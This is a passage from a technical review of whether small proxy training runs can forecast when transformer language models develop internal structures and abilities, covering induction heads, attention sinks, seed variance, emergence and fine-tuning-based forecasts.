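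The timing of the stages was much less regular. Larger Pythia models generally entered each stage earlier than smaller ones, but in Open-GPT2, a family trained on a different web corpus, the 345-million-parameter model entered them later than the 117-million one. Timing also differed between Pythia and the models trained on the Open-GPT2 corpus, whether measured in steps or tokens. The latter, including 18 that Michaelov and colleagues trained themselves, were trained on about 0.5 million tokens per step against Pythia's 2 million, but generally reached the stages in fewer steps. Pythia therefore generally needed more than four times as many tokens to reach the same stage.

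By elimination, the likely causes are the training text, the context length and the learning rate, and a proxy can match all three. Batch size can't be the reason if these stages behave like induction heads, which form in fewer steps when batches are larger. Architecture can't be the whole reason, because some of the 18 new models used Pythia's.

Runs that differed only in seed gave nearly identical curves, apart from small differences in the first 10 steps of some models and one outlying checkpoint. One proxy run is therefore probably enough to estimate when these stages occur, whereas the timing of induction head formation varies noticeably from seed to seed.

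Together, the three measures explained 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions at the point in training when word frequency had the most influence. They explained less afterwards, and least in the largest Pythia models, which were by then starting to beat the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. So the best-documented sequence of stages covers the part of training before large models outperform small ones, and is little help in forecasting the abilities that distinguish large models.

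### Stages in the geometry of the loss

A developer can also look for stages without choosing a skill to measure. The local learning coefficient captures how much freedom a network has to change its weights without raising its loss. Take all the weight settings near the current one whose loss is at most ε higher, and let V be the volume of that region. As ε shrinks, V shrinks roughly as

V ∝ ε^λ

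and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Suppose a network has only two weights, x and y, and its loss is x² + y². The region is a disc of area π × ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is x² alone, y can take any value, and the region is a strip whose width shrinks as √ε, so λ is 1/2. A lower coefficient means that fewer directions in the space of weights matter, and the network is simpler in that sense. Nobody can compute the volume directly for millions of weights, so researchers estimate λ by sampling weight settings near a checkpoint and measuring their loss.

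In 2024, Hoogland, Wang and others used the coefficient to divide training into stages, with boundaries where its curve levels off or turns. They studied a language model of about 3 million parameters and a 50,000-parameter transformer that learned to do linear regression on examples in its input. The language model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then longer sequences. It then formed previous-token heads, followed by induction heads, and finally went through a long period of convergence. Many of the boundaries did not show up in the loss curve.

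The coefficient usually rose as the network built new structure. But in the language model it fell while the previous-token heads were forming, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The theory also assumes that the weights are at a point where the loss is locally flat, which isn't true in the middle of training. The main support for the method is that the stage boundaries it finds match those from separate measurements of behaviour and attention.

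The two networks were of different kinds and did different tasks, so comparing them can't show how the timing of these stages changes with size. The order in the language model agrees with the one Michaelov and colleagues found in models of up to 12 billion parameters. Individual stages also look repeatable at a fixed size. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) shows previous-token heads emerging at roughly similar checkpoints in every seed of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model.

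The order of the stages can change if a developer counts many heads instead of looking for the first few. Xu recorded when models of about 1 billion parameters had 30 heads that attended strongly to the previous token. Pythia had them by the same checkpoint as induction heads, at about 6 billion tokens. OLMo had them by 117 billion tokens, long after induction heads appeared at 23 billion. Induction needs only one or two previous-token heads, so the OLMo result doesn't contradict the usual order. But a forecast of the order has to define each stage the same way in the proxy run and the large run.

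### Syntactic attention

Some attention heads, called syntactic heads, come to link words that depend on each other grammatically. In "The dog chased a cat", a syntactic head links "dog" and "cat" to the verb "chased". In 2024, Chen and others reported that this attention structure appears suddenly in models trained to fill in missing words, and that an abrupt improvement on grammar tests follows.

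Aoyama and Wilcox measured the same structure in models that predict the next word. For each type of grammatical link, they found the attention head that tracked it best and calculated the share of words that this head linked most strongly to the word they depend on. The transition is the first checkpoint at which this share passes a threshold. As in the earlier work, scores on grammar tests rose soon after.

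Aoyama and Wilcox placed the transition to syntactic attention at about 2 billion tokens in Pythia and about 64 million in their own GPT-2-style models with one or two layers. They tested individual heads in detail in Pythia models of 70 million to 410 million parameters. Within Pythia, the transition seems to happen at the same token count over this sixfold range of sizes, though the nearest public checkpoints are about a factor of two apart. The gap of roughly 30 times between the two families probably comes from training settings such as batch size, as it does for induction heads. Aoyama and Wilcox didn't fit a formula for syntactic attention like the later one for induction heads, so developers have no tested way to correct for batch size and are better off matching it in the proxy run.

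### Simple abilities and the circuits behind them

A circuit is the small part of a network that is mostly responsible for its performance on a particular task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed four simple abilities through the training of the Pythia models. One was completing "Tom and Anna went to the park, and Tom threw the ball to" with "Anna", and another was completing "The siege lasted from 1641 to 16" with a later year. The other two were matching a pronoun to a name and a verb to its subject. The team tested behaviour in models with up to 12 billion parameters, but traced circuits only up to 2.8 billion because of the computation required.

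To find a circuit, they scored every connection in the network by how much corrupting it would change the answer, then kept the smallest set of high-scoring connections that retained at least 80% of the model's performance. They repeated this for each of Pythia's 154 public checkpoints and measured how strongly the heads in the circuit showed known behaviours.

Each ability and the attention heads behind it developed at similar token counts across all model sizes. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the ability to choose a later year followed immediately. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in the first task, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models learned that task.

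"Similar" timings here can differ by a factor of about four, since Pythia's checkpoints in that period fall at about 2.1, 4.2, 6.3 and 8.4 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues also rescaled each behaviour's curve relative to its own values over training, so the curves show when the behaviour grew but not whether it was equally strong in every model. Heads that lower the probability of repeated words appeared in the same period but at different speeds and strengths.

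Above a certain size, larger models didn't learn these tasks faster, and on one they learned more slowly. All models above 70 million parameters learned pronouns at roughly the same rate, as did all those above 160 million on the year task. On completing a sentence with the right name, models from 410 million to 2.8 billion learned fastest, while the 6.9- and 12-billion models had learning curves more like the 160-million model's. A 1-billion-parameter proxy would have predicted that the 12-billion model would learn this task earlier than it did. A smaller proxy would have come closer, but a developer has no way to know in advance which size gives the right answer.

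The smallest models are also poor proxies because they can still be behind larger ones when training ends. On these tasks, only Pythia's 70-million-parameter model ended training clearly behind. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which compares circuits in five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, found the same problem on a different task. The four larger models gave the right answer at least 92.9% of the time, while the smallest did so only 30% to 67% of the time. Several of the smallest model's circuit measurements also diverged from those of the other models.

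Individual heads gained and lost behaviours during training, but the network's overall method stayed much the same and was similar across model sizes. Larger models spread it over more components. A developer can therefore expect a proxy run to show what kind of circuit will form in the full run, but not which heads or layers will contain it.

### Attention sinks

Trained transformers often have many attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token, whatever the text is about. Xu counted a head as a sink if it attended to the first token at least 30 times as much as under an even spread of attention, and if it did not attend more strongly to any other kind of target.

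In the three models of about 1 billion parameters that Xu followed, sinks spread in different ways, and much later than induction heads formed. The first two rows give the checkpoints before and after the point where half of all heads had become sinks.

| | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint below half | 80 billion tokens (46% of heads) | 117 billion (7%) | 104 billion (42%) |
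| First checkpoint above half | 300 billion (58%) | 264 billion (70%) | 419 billion (51%) |
| Step number of that checkpoint | 143,000 | 126,000 | 100,000 |
| Fraction of training completed | 100% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| Share of heads at the end | 58% | 81% | 76% |

OLMo and OLMoE could have reached the halfway mark at the same time. OLMo crossed it somewhere between 117 and 264 billion tokens, and OLMoE between 104 and 419 billion. The dates of 264 and 419 billion are the upper ends of these ranges, so they don't show that OLMo crossed first. Pythia's range overlaps both.

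The models differ more clearly in when the share of heads that are sinks began to rise and in the shape of the rise. A tenth of heads were sinks by 6 billion tokens in Pythia and by 41 billion in OLMoE, but OLMo was still below a tenth at 117 billion. OLMo's share then rose by 63 percentage points while its token count slightly more than doubled. The rise was more gradual in OLMoE, where the share rose by 39 points while the token count grew fivefold, and it was also gradual in Pythia.

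Because the models are about the same size, something other than size caused these differences. Xu lists the same corpus, DCLM, for OLMo and OLMoE, and attributes the difference in shape to OLMoE being a mixture of experts. Architecture is a plausible cause, but OLMoE also used about 4.2 million tokens per step, against OLMo's 2.1 million. The comparison between Pythia and OLMo mixes a change of corpus with smaller changes in architecture. Xu had only one seed of each model, so chance could also explain part of the differences. A proxy meant to forecast sinks should at least use the full run's corpus, architecture and batch size.

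The layers where attention sinks form vary less between models than the timing does. In all three models, the first sinks formed in the middle layers or just below them, and none formed in the first two layers. If this holds generally, a two-layer proxy would never show an attention sink, even though it is deep enough to show when induction heads form.

Sinks also help explain why the early and final induction circuits share only about a third of their heads. In Pythia, the three early induction heads that dropped out had all turned into sinks, and removing them from the finished model no longer hurt copying. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads instead came to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token, which is a step in induction. Removing one of them still lowered copying accuracy by about 3 percentage points. In OLMo, the mismatch came from new heads joining the circuit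 late. Heads that became sinks remained sinks at every later checkpoint in all three models.

### Changes that come later or never settle

Xu's comparison holds model size roughly fixed. The best evidence on how something related to sinks changes with size comes from massive activations. These are single values inside the network that grow thousands of times larger than the typical one. They stay almost constant whatever the input and steer attention towards particular tokens, often the first.

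*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median one in nine Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The final ratio was 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 at 1.4 billion parameters and 3,200 in the largest. A common definition of massive activations requires a ratio of at least 1,000, so by that definition the smallest model never develops them, although its curves look much like those of the larger models. Applying that threshold to a proxy that small would miss the pattern.

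Two shapes appeared at every size. In the first few layers and the last one or two, the ratio rose quickly, peaked within the first 60,000 steps (about 40% of training) and then declined. In the middle layers of most models it climbed more and more slowly until the end, so there was no sudden change to date. One formula with five adjustable numbers fitted nearly all the curves closely:

ratio at step t = A × e^(−λx) × log(x) + K, where x = γt + t₀

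Here A sets the height of the curve, λ sets how fast it declines (it isn't the learning coefficient above), and K is the level it approaches. γ stretches time and t₀ shifts it. The close fit is weaker evidence of shared timing than it looks, because the researchers fitted all five numbers separately for each layer of each model. When they tried to predict the numbers from a model's depth, width and number of heads, they predicted the level in late training well, but the timing and height of the rise only moderately well. So even among models with identical data and batch size, a developer could forecast the eventual size of these activations more reliably than when they will grow.

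At least one signal consistently comes later in larger models. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that pockets of predictable structure in how Pythia models change during training start later as the models grow from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Width and depth had separate effects. Among models with 24 layers, the pockets started at about step 48,000 in the 410-million-parameter model and at about step 100,000 in the wider 1.4-billion-parameter model. Among models of the same width, they had started by the end of training in the one with 24 layers but not in the one with 16.

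This is a problem for the usual advice to shrink a proxy's width and keep all its layers. Here such a proxy would have predicted the onset at half the correct step count, and one with fewer layers might have missed it. muP might remove some of the effect of width, since the Pythia models were not matched, but we can't tell from these runs.

### Loss as a time axis

If larger models learn faster, a developer can compare runs by how much they have learned. The simplest measure of this is the loss, which is available at every step. The exam-question results of Du and colleagues support comparing runs by loss, and *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* tested the idea on a much smaller scale, where the researchers could track separate abilities closely.

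Their four transformers, from 212,000 to 10.7 million parameters, read sequences of points. Within each sequence, the same hidden rotation turns each point into the next. The researchers cut several sequences into pieces, mixed the pieces together and put a label before each piece to show which sequence it continues. When a label reappears, the model has to remember that sequence and continue it. To predict the first point after a label, the model has to use the label. From the second point on, it can identify the sequence from the previous point.

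Larger models acquired both abilities after fewer training examples. Plotted against the loss on unseen sequences, the differences nearly vanished:

- Every model began to predict the second point when its loss fell to slightly above 0.1.
- Every model began to predict the first point at a loss of about 0.065.
- In one variant of the task, the smallest model was an exception, gaining the second of these abilities at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

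The two abilities also keep their surprising order when plotted against loss, since models could continue a sequence before they could use its label to restart it. A similar gap appeared in OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, when it was asked to translate Spanish sentences marked only with arbitrary letters. Its ability to produce the second word of a translation had been improving gradually, while its ability to produce the first jumped at around 50,000 steps. The gap disappeared when the labels were "Spanish" and "English" instead.

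The smaller models trained with larger batches and higher learning rates, which weakens the comparison across sizes, more so when timing is measured in tokens than in loss. The smallest model's batch was 4 times that of the 2.42-million-parameter model in one variant and 8 times in the other, so part of the small models' delay may come from batch size. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of model size. Measuring timing by loss would hide a delay caused by batch size, which is one of its advantages for forecasting.

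To forecast by loss, a developer measures the proxy's loss on a fixed set of held-out text when the ability appears, then predicts when the full run will reach the same loss on that text. Suppose the proxy gains an ability at 60 billion tokens and a loss of 2.5, and the full run should reach 2.5 after 15 billion tokens. The full run should then gain the ability at 15 billion tokens if it depends on loss, or at 60 billion if it depends on token count, so using the wrong measure puts the forecast off by a factor of four. A developer who doesn't know which applies can monitor the full run from 15 billion to 60 billion tokens, which takes a lot of testing but is safer than trusting either forecast.

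Loss-based forecasts work best when the small and large runs use the same text and tokenizer, and when the ability depends on many things the model has to learn first. The second condition probably fits answering exam questions better than forming a single attention head. Induction heads form after a number of tokens that doesn't detectably depend on model size, so a loss-based forecast would be too early for them.

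Some proxies never reach the necessary loss, and late loss curves are too flat to give precise dates, but using loss as the axis also has more ordinary problems. If the developer changes the mixture of training text during the run, the training loss can jump without any change in ability, so loss has to be measured on fixed held-out text. In the recall experiments, held-out loss rose again late in training, especially in the larger models, so the same loss occurred at two different times. The largest model even did better on its training sequences than a perfect predictor could, which means it had memorised some of them.

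Loss might also explain the timing of some stages where tokens and steps do not. Larger Pythia models pass through the word-sequence stages earlier, as we would expect if those stages happen at fixed losses. Michaelov and colleagues compared only steps and tokens when discussing this timing, but anyone could use the public checkpoints to plot the same curves against loss. Open-GPT2 would be a good test because the order is reversed there, so loss can explain the timing only if the larger model also took longer to reach each loss.

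### Timing by stage

The table rates each stage by how well its timing held across the sizes tested. All the dates for internal changes come from models of at most 12 billion parameters, so applying any row to a frontier run means extrapolating.

| Stage | Sizes tested | Best time axis | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, then longer sequences | 14 million to 12 billion | None yet; steps and tokens both fail between families | Order the same in every model; larger is earlier in Pythia and later in Open-GPT2 |
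| Stages in the local learning coefficient | 3 million (language) and 50,000 (regression) | Not tested across sizes | Order in the language model agrees with the row above; dates unknown |
| Syntactic attention | One- and two-layer GPT-2 models; Pythia, 70 to 410 million | Tokens, with the same batch size | About 2 billion tokens in Pythia, but 64 million in the small GPT-2 models |
| Simple language tasks | Pythia, 70 million to 12 billion (circuits up to 2.8 billion) | Tokens, with the same batch size | Key heads within about a factor of four; the largest models are slower on one task |
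| Attention sinks | Three models of about 1 billion | None yet | Start and shape vary with corpus, architecture or batch size; effect of size untested |
| Massive activations | Pythia, 14 million to 12 billion | Steps, roughly | Same shapes at every size; timing only moderately predictable |
| Pockets of predictable structure | Pythia, 70 million to 1.4 billion | None yet | Later in larger models; depth and width act separately |
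| Recall of labelled sequences | 212,000 to 10.7 million | Loss | Nearly the same loss at every size, with one exception |
| Exam questions and word problems | 1.5 to 32 billion | Loss | Same threshold at all three sizes, on one fixed mixture of text |

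## Can a small run show whether a transition will happen at all?

If a transition appears in a small run, it will probably also appear in a larger run on the same text, because larger models usually gain abilities earlier and more reliably. If it doesn't appear, the developer learns much less. The transition may be absent by chance, or the model may be too small to show it with any seed. Training more seeds makes a chance miss less likely but doesn't help if the model is too small. Two indirect methods have worked in limited cases: provoking a large model's failures in a small one, and fine-tuning small models to bring out an ability early.

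### Ten seeds at each size

The best evidence on the role of chance in language models comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia models of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. They gave each model a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token, and checked whether its top prediction was the missing token. They counted the ability as appearing midway between the first saved checkpoint that gave the right answer and the checkpoint before it.

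At the smaller sizes, some seeds learned the task and others never did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds learned it. The point in training at which they learned it varied from seed to seed, and larger models learned earlier on average. Three other tasks gave similar results, though their difficulty differed. Even small models learned early to complete a repeated word, while the ability to complete a sentence with the right name was often missing from most seeds at around 124 million parameters. Larger models may not always learn earlier, since Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia's two largest models learned the name task more slowly than its mid-sized ones.

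"All ten seeds" refers to a single test string. A model can learn to copy one string thousands of steps before another, and when the researchers compared several strings at 410 million parameters, they kept only the seven seeds that could copy all of them.

### What the patching test shows

Baherwani and colleagues then asked what changes inside a model when it learns a task. They took the first checkpoint that solved it and the one just before, and ran this test:

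1. Run the later checkpoint on the test string and record where each attention head attends.
2. Run the earlier checkpoint on the same string, but force one head to use its later attention pattern.
3. Record how much this raises the probability of the right answer, and repeat for every head.
4. Force the 16 most helpful heads to use their later patterns all at once.

Step 4 recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance, so the rest of the earlier network could already perform most of the task once its heads attended to the right tokens. One important head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, and the model needed both.

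This is good evidence that finding the right attention pattern is the bottleneck for these tasks. But the test can't forecast a transition, because it copies the pattern from a checkpoint that has already learned the task, and a proxy that never learns the task has no such checkpoint.

### More heads help more than bigger heads

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial tasks where the ideal pattern is known. In one task, the model reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more, each determined by three of the first 16. The loss stayed flat and then fell in sudden jumps as heads learned to attend to the right bits. Models trained from different seeds learned the output bits in different orders. When the researchers biased the heads towards the right bits from the start, the model learned the task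 almost immediately.

Longer inputs made the search much harder. With 32 bits, the models made almost no progress in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all 32. A proxy trained on shorter passages could therefore learn some skills more easily than the full run would.

The researchers varied the number of heads from 1 to 128 while keeping the total width at 128. Models with more heads generally learned better. On the bit task, even 128 heads of dimension 1 succeeded. On a second task, where the model had to infer a hidden rule from earlier rows of a grid, models with heads that small learned much more slowly, probably because each head also has to store information about the rule. So extra heads help as long as each is above some minimum size, which depends on the task.

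The researchers suggest that each head searches for the pattern separately, so a model with more heads makes more attempts. If each head independently had a 5% chance of finding a pattern, the chance that at least one would find it is 19% with 4 heads and 96% with 64. Real heads are not independent, but the calculation shows why a proxy with few heads could miss a skill that the full run learns easily.

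A developer could keep the full run's number of heads in the proxy and shrink each head, but only to a point. A model of width 256 with 64 heads would have heads of dimension 4, which is probably too small for language, so 16 heads of dimension 16 might be a better compromise. The evidence for keeping the number of heads high comes only from the artificial tasks. Pythia's larger models differ from the smaller ones in width and depth as well as in number of heads, so comparing them can't establish which of these matters.

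### Scores with two peaks

Chance also affects how well a model performs at the end of training. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the scores fell into a high group and a low group. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. Researchers who train one model per size will usually see a score near the most common one, so a gradual rise in the odds of success can look like an ability that appears suddenly at a particular size.

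The researchers found the same split in larger language models, using a method that takes less compute than training from scratch. They took Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training on mixtures of news text and exam questions, repeating this 80 times per mixture. When 10% of the mixture was exam questions, some of the smaller models scored near zero because they never learned to answer in multiple-choice format, while the others scored 25% (the level of random guessing) or more. The larger models all scored around 25% or above. Much of this jump comes from learning the answer format rather than from knowledge, and restarting only the top of a trained model is an imperfect substitute for an independent run.

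The distribution of training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak, so it gave no sign that the runs would split into two groups on the exam.

Chance can still affect what larger models learn. Researchers trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. Most three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the simpler rule. A proxy run can't show which rule the full-size model will learn if that depends on the full run's own random seed.

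### How much ten failures rule out

Suppose a developer trains ten proxies and the transition appears in none. If each run has a chance p of showing it, the probability of ten failures is (1 − p)^10. This is about 5% when p = 26%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, ten failures do not rule out a chance as high as 26% per run.

| Proxies trained, all without the transition | Highest chance per run still plausible |
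|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The same calculation applies to successes. All ten of Baherwani and colleagues' 160-million-parameter models learned to repeat the string, but the chance that another seed would fail could still be as high as 26%.

Ten proxies, each with a thirtieth of the full run's parameters, would use a third of the full run's compute if each trained on all of its text, and about 1% if each trained on a thirtieth of the text. Training on less text makes the proxies practical to run, but it leaves less time for a late transition to appear.

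The table also applies only to the proxy's own size. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, results were mixed at one size and uniform at three times that size, so a transition with a 5% chance in the proxy could be nearly certain in the full run. Occasionally the chance falls with size, as it did on Ootani's medium-difficulty puzzles. The average score on Zhao and colleagues' counting task also fell over some ranges of size.

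Spreading the seeds over several sizes is more informative because it shows how the success rate changes with size. If 1 of 10 runs succeeds at 50 million parameters, 4 of 10 at 100 million and 8 of 10 at 200 million, the full run will very likely succeed. Each rate is uncertain (4 successes in 10 are compatible with anything from 12% to 74%), but the upward trend is useful. If every size is too small to learn the skill, all the rates are zero and there is no trend to extrapolate.

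### Too small for any seed

Zhao and colleagues found that successful runs appear suddenly at a minimum size. On the addition task, the minimum was three layers when the researchers varied depth and two heads per layer when they varied width. One-layer models of any width added numbers perfectly at the lengths they had trained on but never learned to add longer ones. The minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so training many seeds can reveal a skill in smaller models than single runs would suggest. More seeds don't help below the minimum, and they can't correct for the average differences between narrow and wide networks.

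A small or short run can contain signs of a skill that don't appear in its loss. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, such as adding binary numbers and searching a graph. Across 18,544 runs, they varied the compute by a factor of a million or more and tuned the settings at each level of compute. On six tasks, the best achievable loss barely improved over a long range of compute and then fell steeply. The same drop appeared within single training runs.

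The researchers then looked for intermediate results inside the networks. Adding binary numbers requires carrying digits, so they trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to read the carry digit from the model's activations. The probes could do this before the model's loss on the task began to fall. The researchers call such internal results quiet features. They removed each one and compared the effect with that of removing a random direction from the activations. Without the carry, accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on 16-digit sums and by 75 on 64-digit sums. Some features mattered little, and removing the model's record of the first number's digits had no effect on 16-digit sums.

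The loss probably gives little sign of progress because the answer needs several intermediate results at once. A model that tracks the carry but not the digits still gets the sum wrong, so its loss hardly moves until it has all the intermediate results.

A flat loss in a proxy is weak evidence that the full run won't gain the skill, because a model can learn quiet features while its loss is flat. The probing experiments show these features in shorter runs of one model size, but whether they appear in smaller models is untested. The method also requires knowing which intermediate results to look for, and nobody has such a list for abilities like writing software exploits. Some features became harder to read after the loss fell, so probing only late checkpoints could miss them. Naidu and colleagues leave open whether language models have similar quiet periods. Howe used a related internal sign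 to forecast a transition later in the same run, without a proxy.

Bad settings can also make a small model look incapable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws, which predict loss from model size and training data, to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. No scaling law was visible when they tried 4 combinations of settings per size. It was clear with 64 combinations and accurate only with 256. At 4 million parameters, 8% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. So a developer should tune a proxy thoroughly before concluding that it cannot learn a skill. The smallest of these models train in under an hour on one chip, so a wide search is practical. Lourie and colleagues measured loss, not transitions, and they note that muP might change how sensitivity to settings varies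 with size.

### Is the jump in the model or in the score?

In 2022, Wei and others called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. According to *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, the typical pattern is that models perform at random up to a certain scale and well above random beyond it. Wei and others concluded that such abilities "cannot be predicted by simply extrapolating" from smaller models, as quoted in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). If that were true of every emergent ability, a proxy's scores could never forecast one.

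In 2023, Schaeffer and others replied that many of these jumps come from how the answers are scored. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and only a completely correct answer counts. A model that gets each token right half the time scores 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. Per-token accuracy improves steadily while the score seems to jump. For abilities of this kind, a developer can forecast the jump by extrapolating the proxy's per-token accuracy.

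Several later studies found jumps that survive this correction. Zhao and colleagues note that, by Schaeffer and others' own count, 8% of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, still had jumps after it. They also found two separate groups of runs when they measured loss instead of accuracy, and sometimes the groups were visible only in the loss. Baherwani and colleagues found a jump in the probability of the right token itself, although their checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, which could make a fairly quick rise look instantaneous. The drops that Naidu and colleagues found were in the loss, which is already a continuous measure.

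*Large Language Models and Emergence* argues that emergence should mean a reorganisation of a system that allows a new, often simpler description of it, so a sudden rise in a score isn't enough. A developer would have to look inside the network to find emergence in this sense.

Each side is right about some abilities. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably, and conclude that careful scoring removes some of the irregularity but not all of it. A developer should therefore use a continuous score for the proxy, and treat any jump that remains as a real risk that the proxy will miss a transition. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) adds that proxies alone can't establish whether a result holds at larger scale, so checking requires training larger models.

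### Provoking a large model's failures in a small one

Developers of large models sometimes see training fail in ways that never occurred at smaller sizes with the same settings. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, showed that small models can fail in the same ways if the learning rate is high enough. They reproduced two known failures:

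- **Growing attention scores.** The scores become so large that each token puts nearly all its attention on one other token, and training breaks down. Researchers had reported this in an image model with 22 billion parameters.
- **Drifting output scores.** The logits become very negative, usually late in training. This happened in a model with only 2.4 million parameters.

The remedies developers had used in large models also worked in the small ones. Normalising the queries and keys before multiplying them controls growing attention scores, and a small penalty keeps drifting logits in range.

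The researchers also forecast a divergence. They recorded the largest attention score in the first layer at step 2,000 for models of several sizes and learning rates. Every run with a largest score above 10,000 had diverged. They fitted a curve to the scores at each learning rate, and the curve for 0.01 predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass 10,000. They trained that model without the remedy and it diverged, with a largest score close to the predicted one.

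Their other forecast was based on gradients shrinking as models grow. When AdamW divides a gradient by its recent size, it adds a tiny constant to the divisor, by default 0.00000001, to prevent division by zero. The constant barely matters when gradients are much larger, but it halves the update when they are the same size. At the largest model size and learning rate, gradients had shrunk nearly to the size of the constant. Lowering the constant improved the loss of the 4.8-billion-parameter model, which supported the diagnosis.

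These results show that a developer can use small models to learn that a failure is possible, test a remedy, and sometimes predict which larger model will fail. They can't be used to predict the step at which it will happen, because raising the learning rate deliberately breaks the match between the small and large runs. The study also left out sudden loss spikes. muP kept the best learning rate stable, but models trained with it at high learning rates still needed the attention remedy, so matched settings alone don't prevent this failure.

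*Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025) adapts the approach to study failures caused by storing numbers with few bits, which makes training cheaper. The researchers built a small artificial model that reproduced many of the qualitative behaviours of large-scale training. They chose settings that avoid ordinary loss spikes, so that any remaining failure was more likely to come from the low precision.

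### Fine-tuning small models to forecast larger ones

Raising the learning rate can cause a failure in a small model, but it doesn't give the model a new ability. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a task, sometimes gives it one. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) uses fine-tuning to forecast abilities that small models don't show when given only a few examples in the prompt.

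They measured the size of a model by its pretraining loss L and described each ability with a bent line:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Performance stays at the floor B until the loss falls below E, and then rises at a rate set by A. Fine-tuning raises E, so weaker models gain the ability, and more examples raise it further. With D fine-tuning examples, the shift followed

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

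where k, α and C are fitted numbers. To forecast when a model will have the ability without fine-tuning, they set D to the handful of examples in the prompt.

Suppose the ability appears at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 4,000 examples, at 2.1 with 1,000 and at 2.0 with 250, so each fourfold cut in examples lowers the threshold by 0.1. Going from 250 examples to 5 is a 50-fold cut, which lowers it by about another 0.28. The ability should then appear without fine-tuning at a loss of about 1.72, and this forecast is possible even if the proxy's loss never fell below 1.95.

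Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. To see how far ahead the method works, they removed the later small-model checkpoints until the forecasts failed:

| Benchmark | What it tests | How far ahead, in compute |
|---|---|---|
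| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

This is the most direct evidence that small models can reveal an ability they don't yet have. But the proxy is expensive, because it needs a quarter as much compute as the model it forecasts. For abilities that existing models already show in part, Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI's forecasts across a factor of 1,000 in compute.

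They also used the method on a harder case, but nobody has checked the forecast. All three LLaMA 2 models, up to 70 billion parameters, almost always failed APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The method predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The predicted loss is only about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion model, so an error of 0.1, which counted as a success in the earlier tests, would be large here. The verified forecasts stop at 13 billion parameters, and the most direct evidence on transitions inside models stops at about 12 billion, so using the method for frontier runs means extrapolating.

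Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning shifts the threshold. It may speed up a change inside the model or only bring out something already there. They expect forecasts based on fine-tuning to work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those of AI agents. A developer also needs training examples of the ability, which may not exist for something like deception. If they do exist, training on them would make the small model more dangerous.

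The method assumes that models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities. Lourie and colleagues make the same assumption and cite a 2025 study that supports it for models trained on the same data, even with different architectures and tokenizers. The assumption has limits, since the 80 Qwen2.5 runs split into two groups on the exam despite having similar training losses. A developer can therefore use loss to estimate roughly when an ability becomes likely, but near the threshold, whether a single full run has the ability may still depend on chance.

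## Can early measurements on the full run correct the forecast?

Small runs can show how long before a transition some internal change, called a precursor, appears. A developer can then watch for the precursor in the full run and estimate the transition's date from it. This corrects much of the error in a date copied from the proxy, because the precursor's timing already reflects the full run's own seed, learning rate and batch size. The method has worked for induction heads in very small models. In a large run, however, an early transition would follow its precursor by only minutes, and for most abilities nobody knows what the precursor is.

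### A precursor of induction heads

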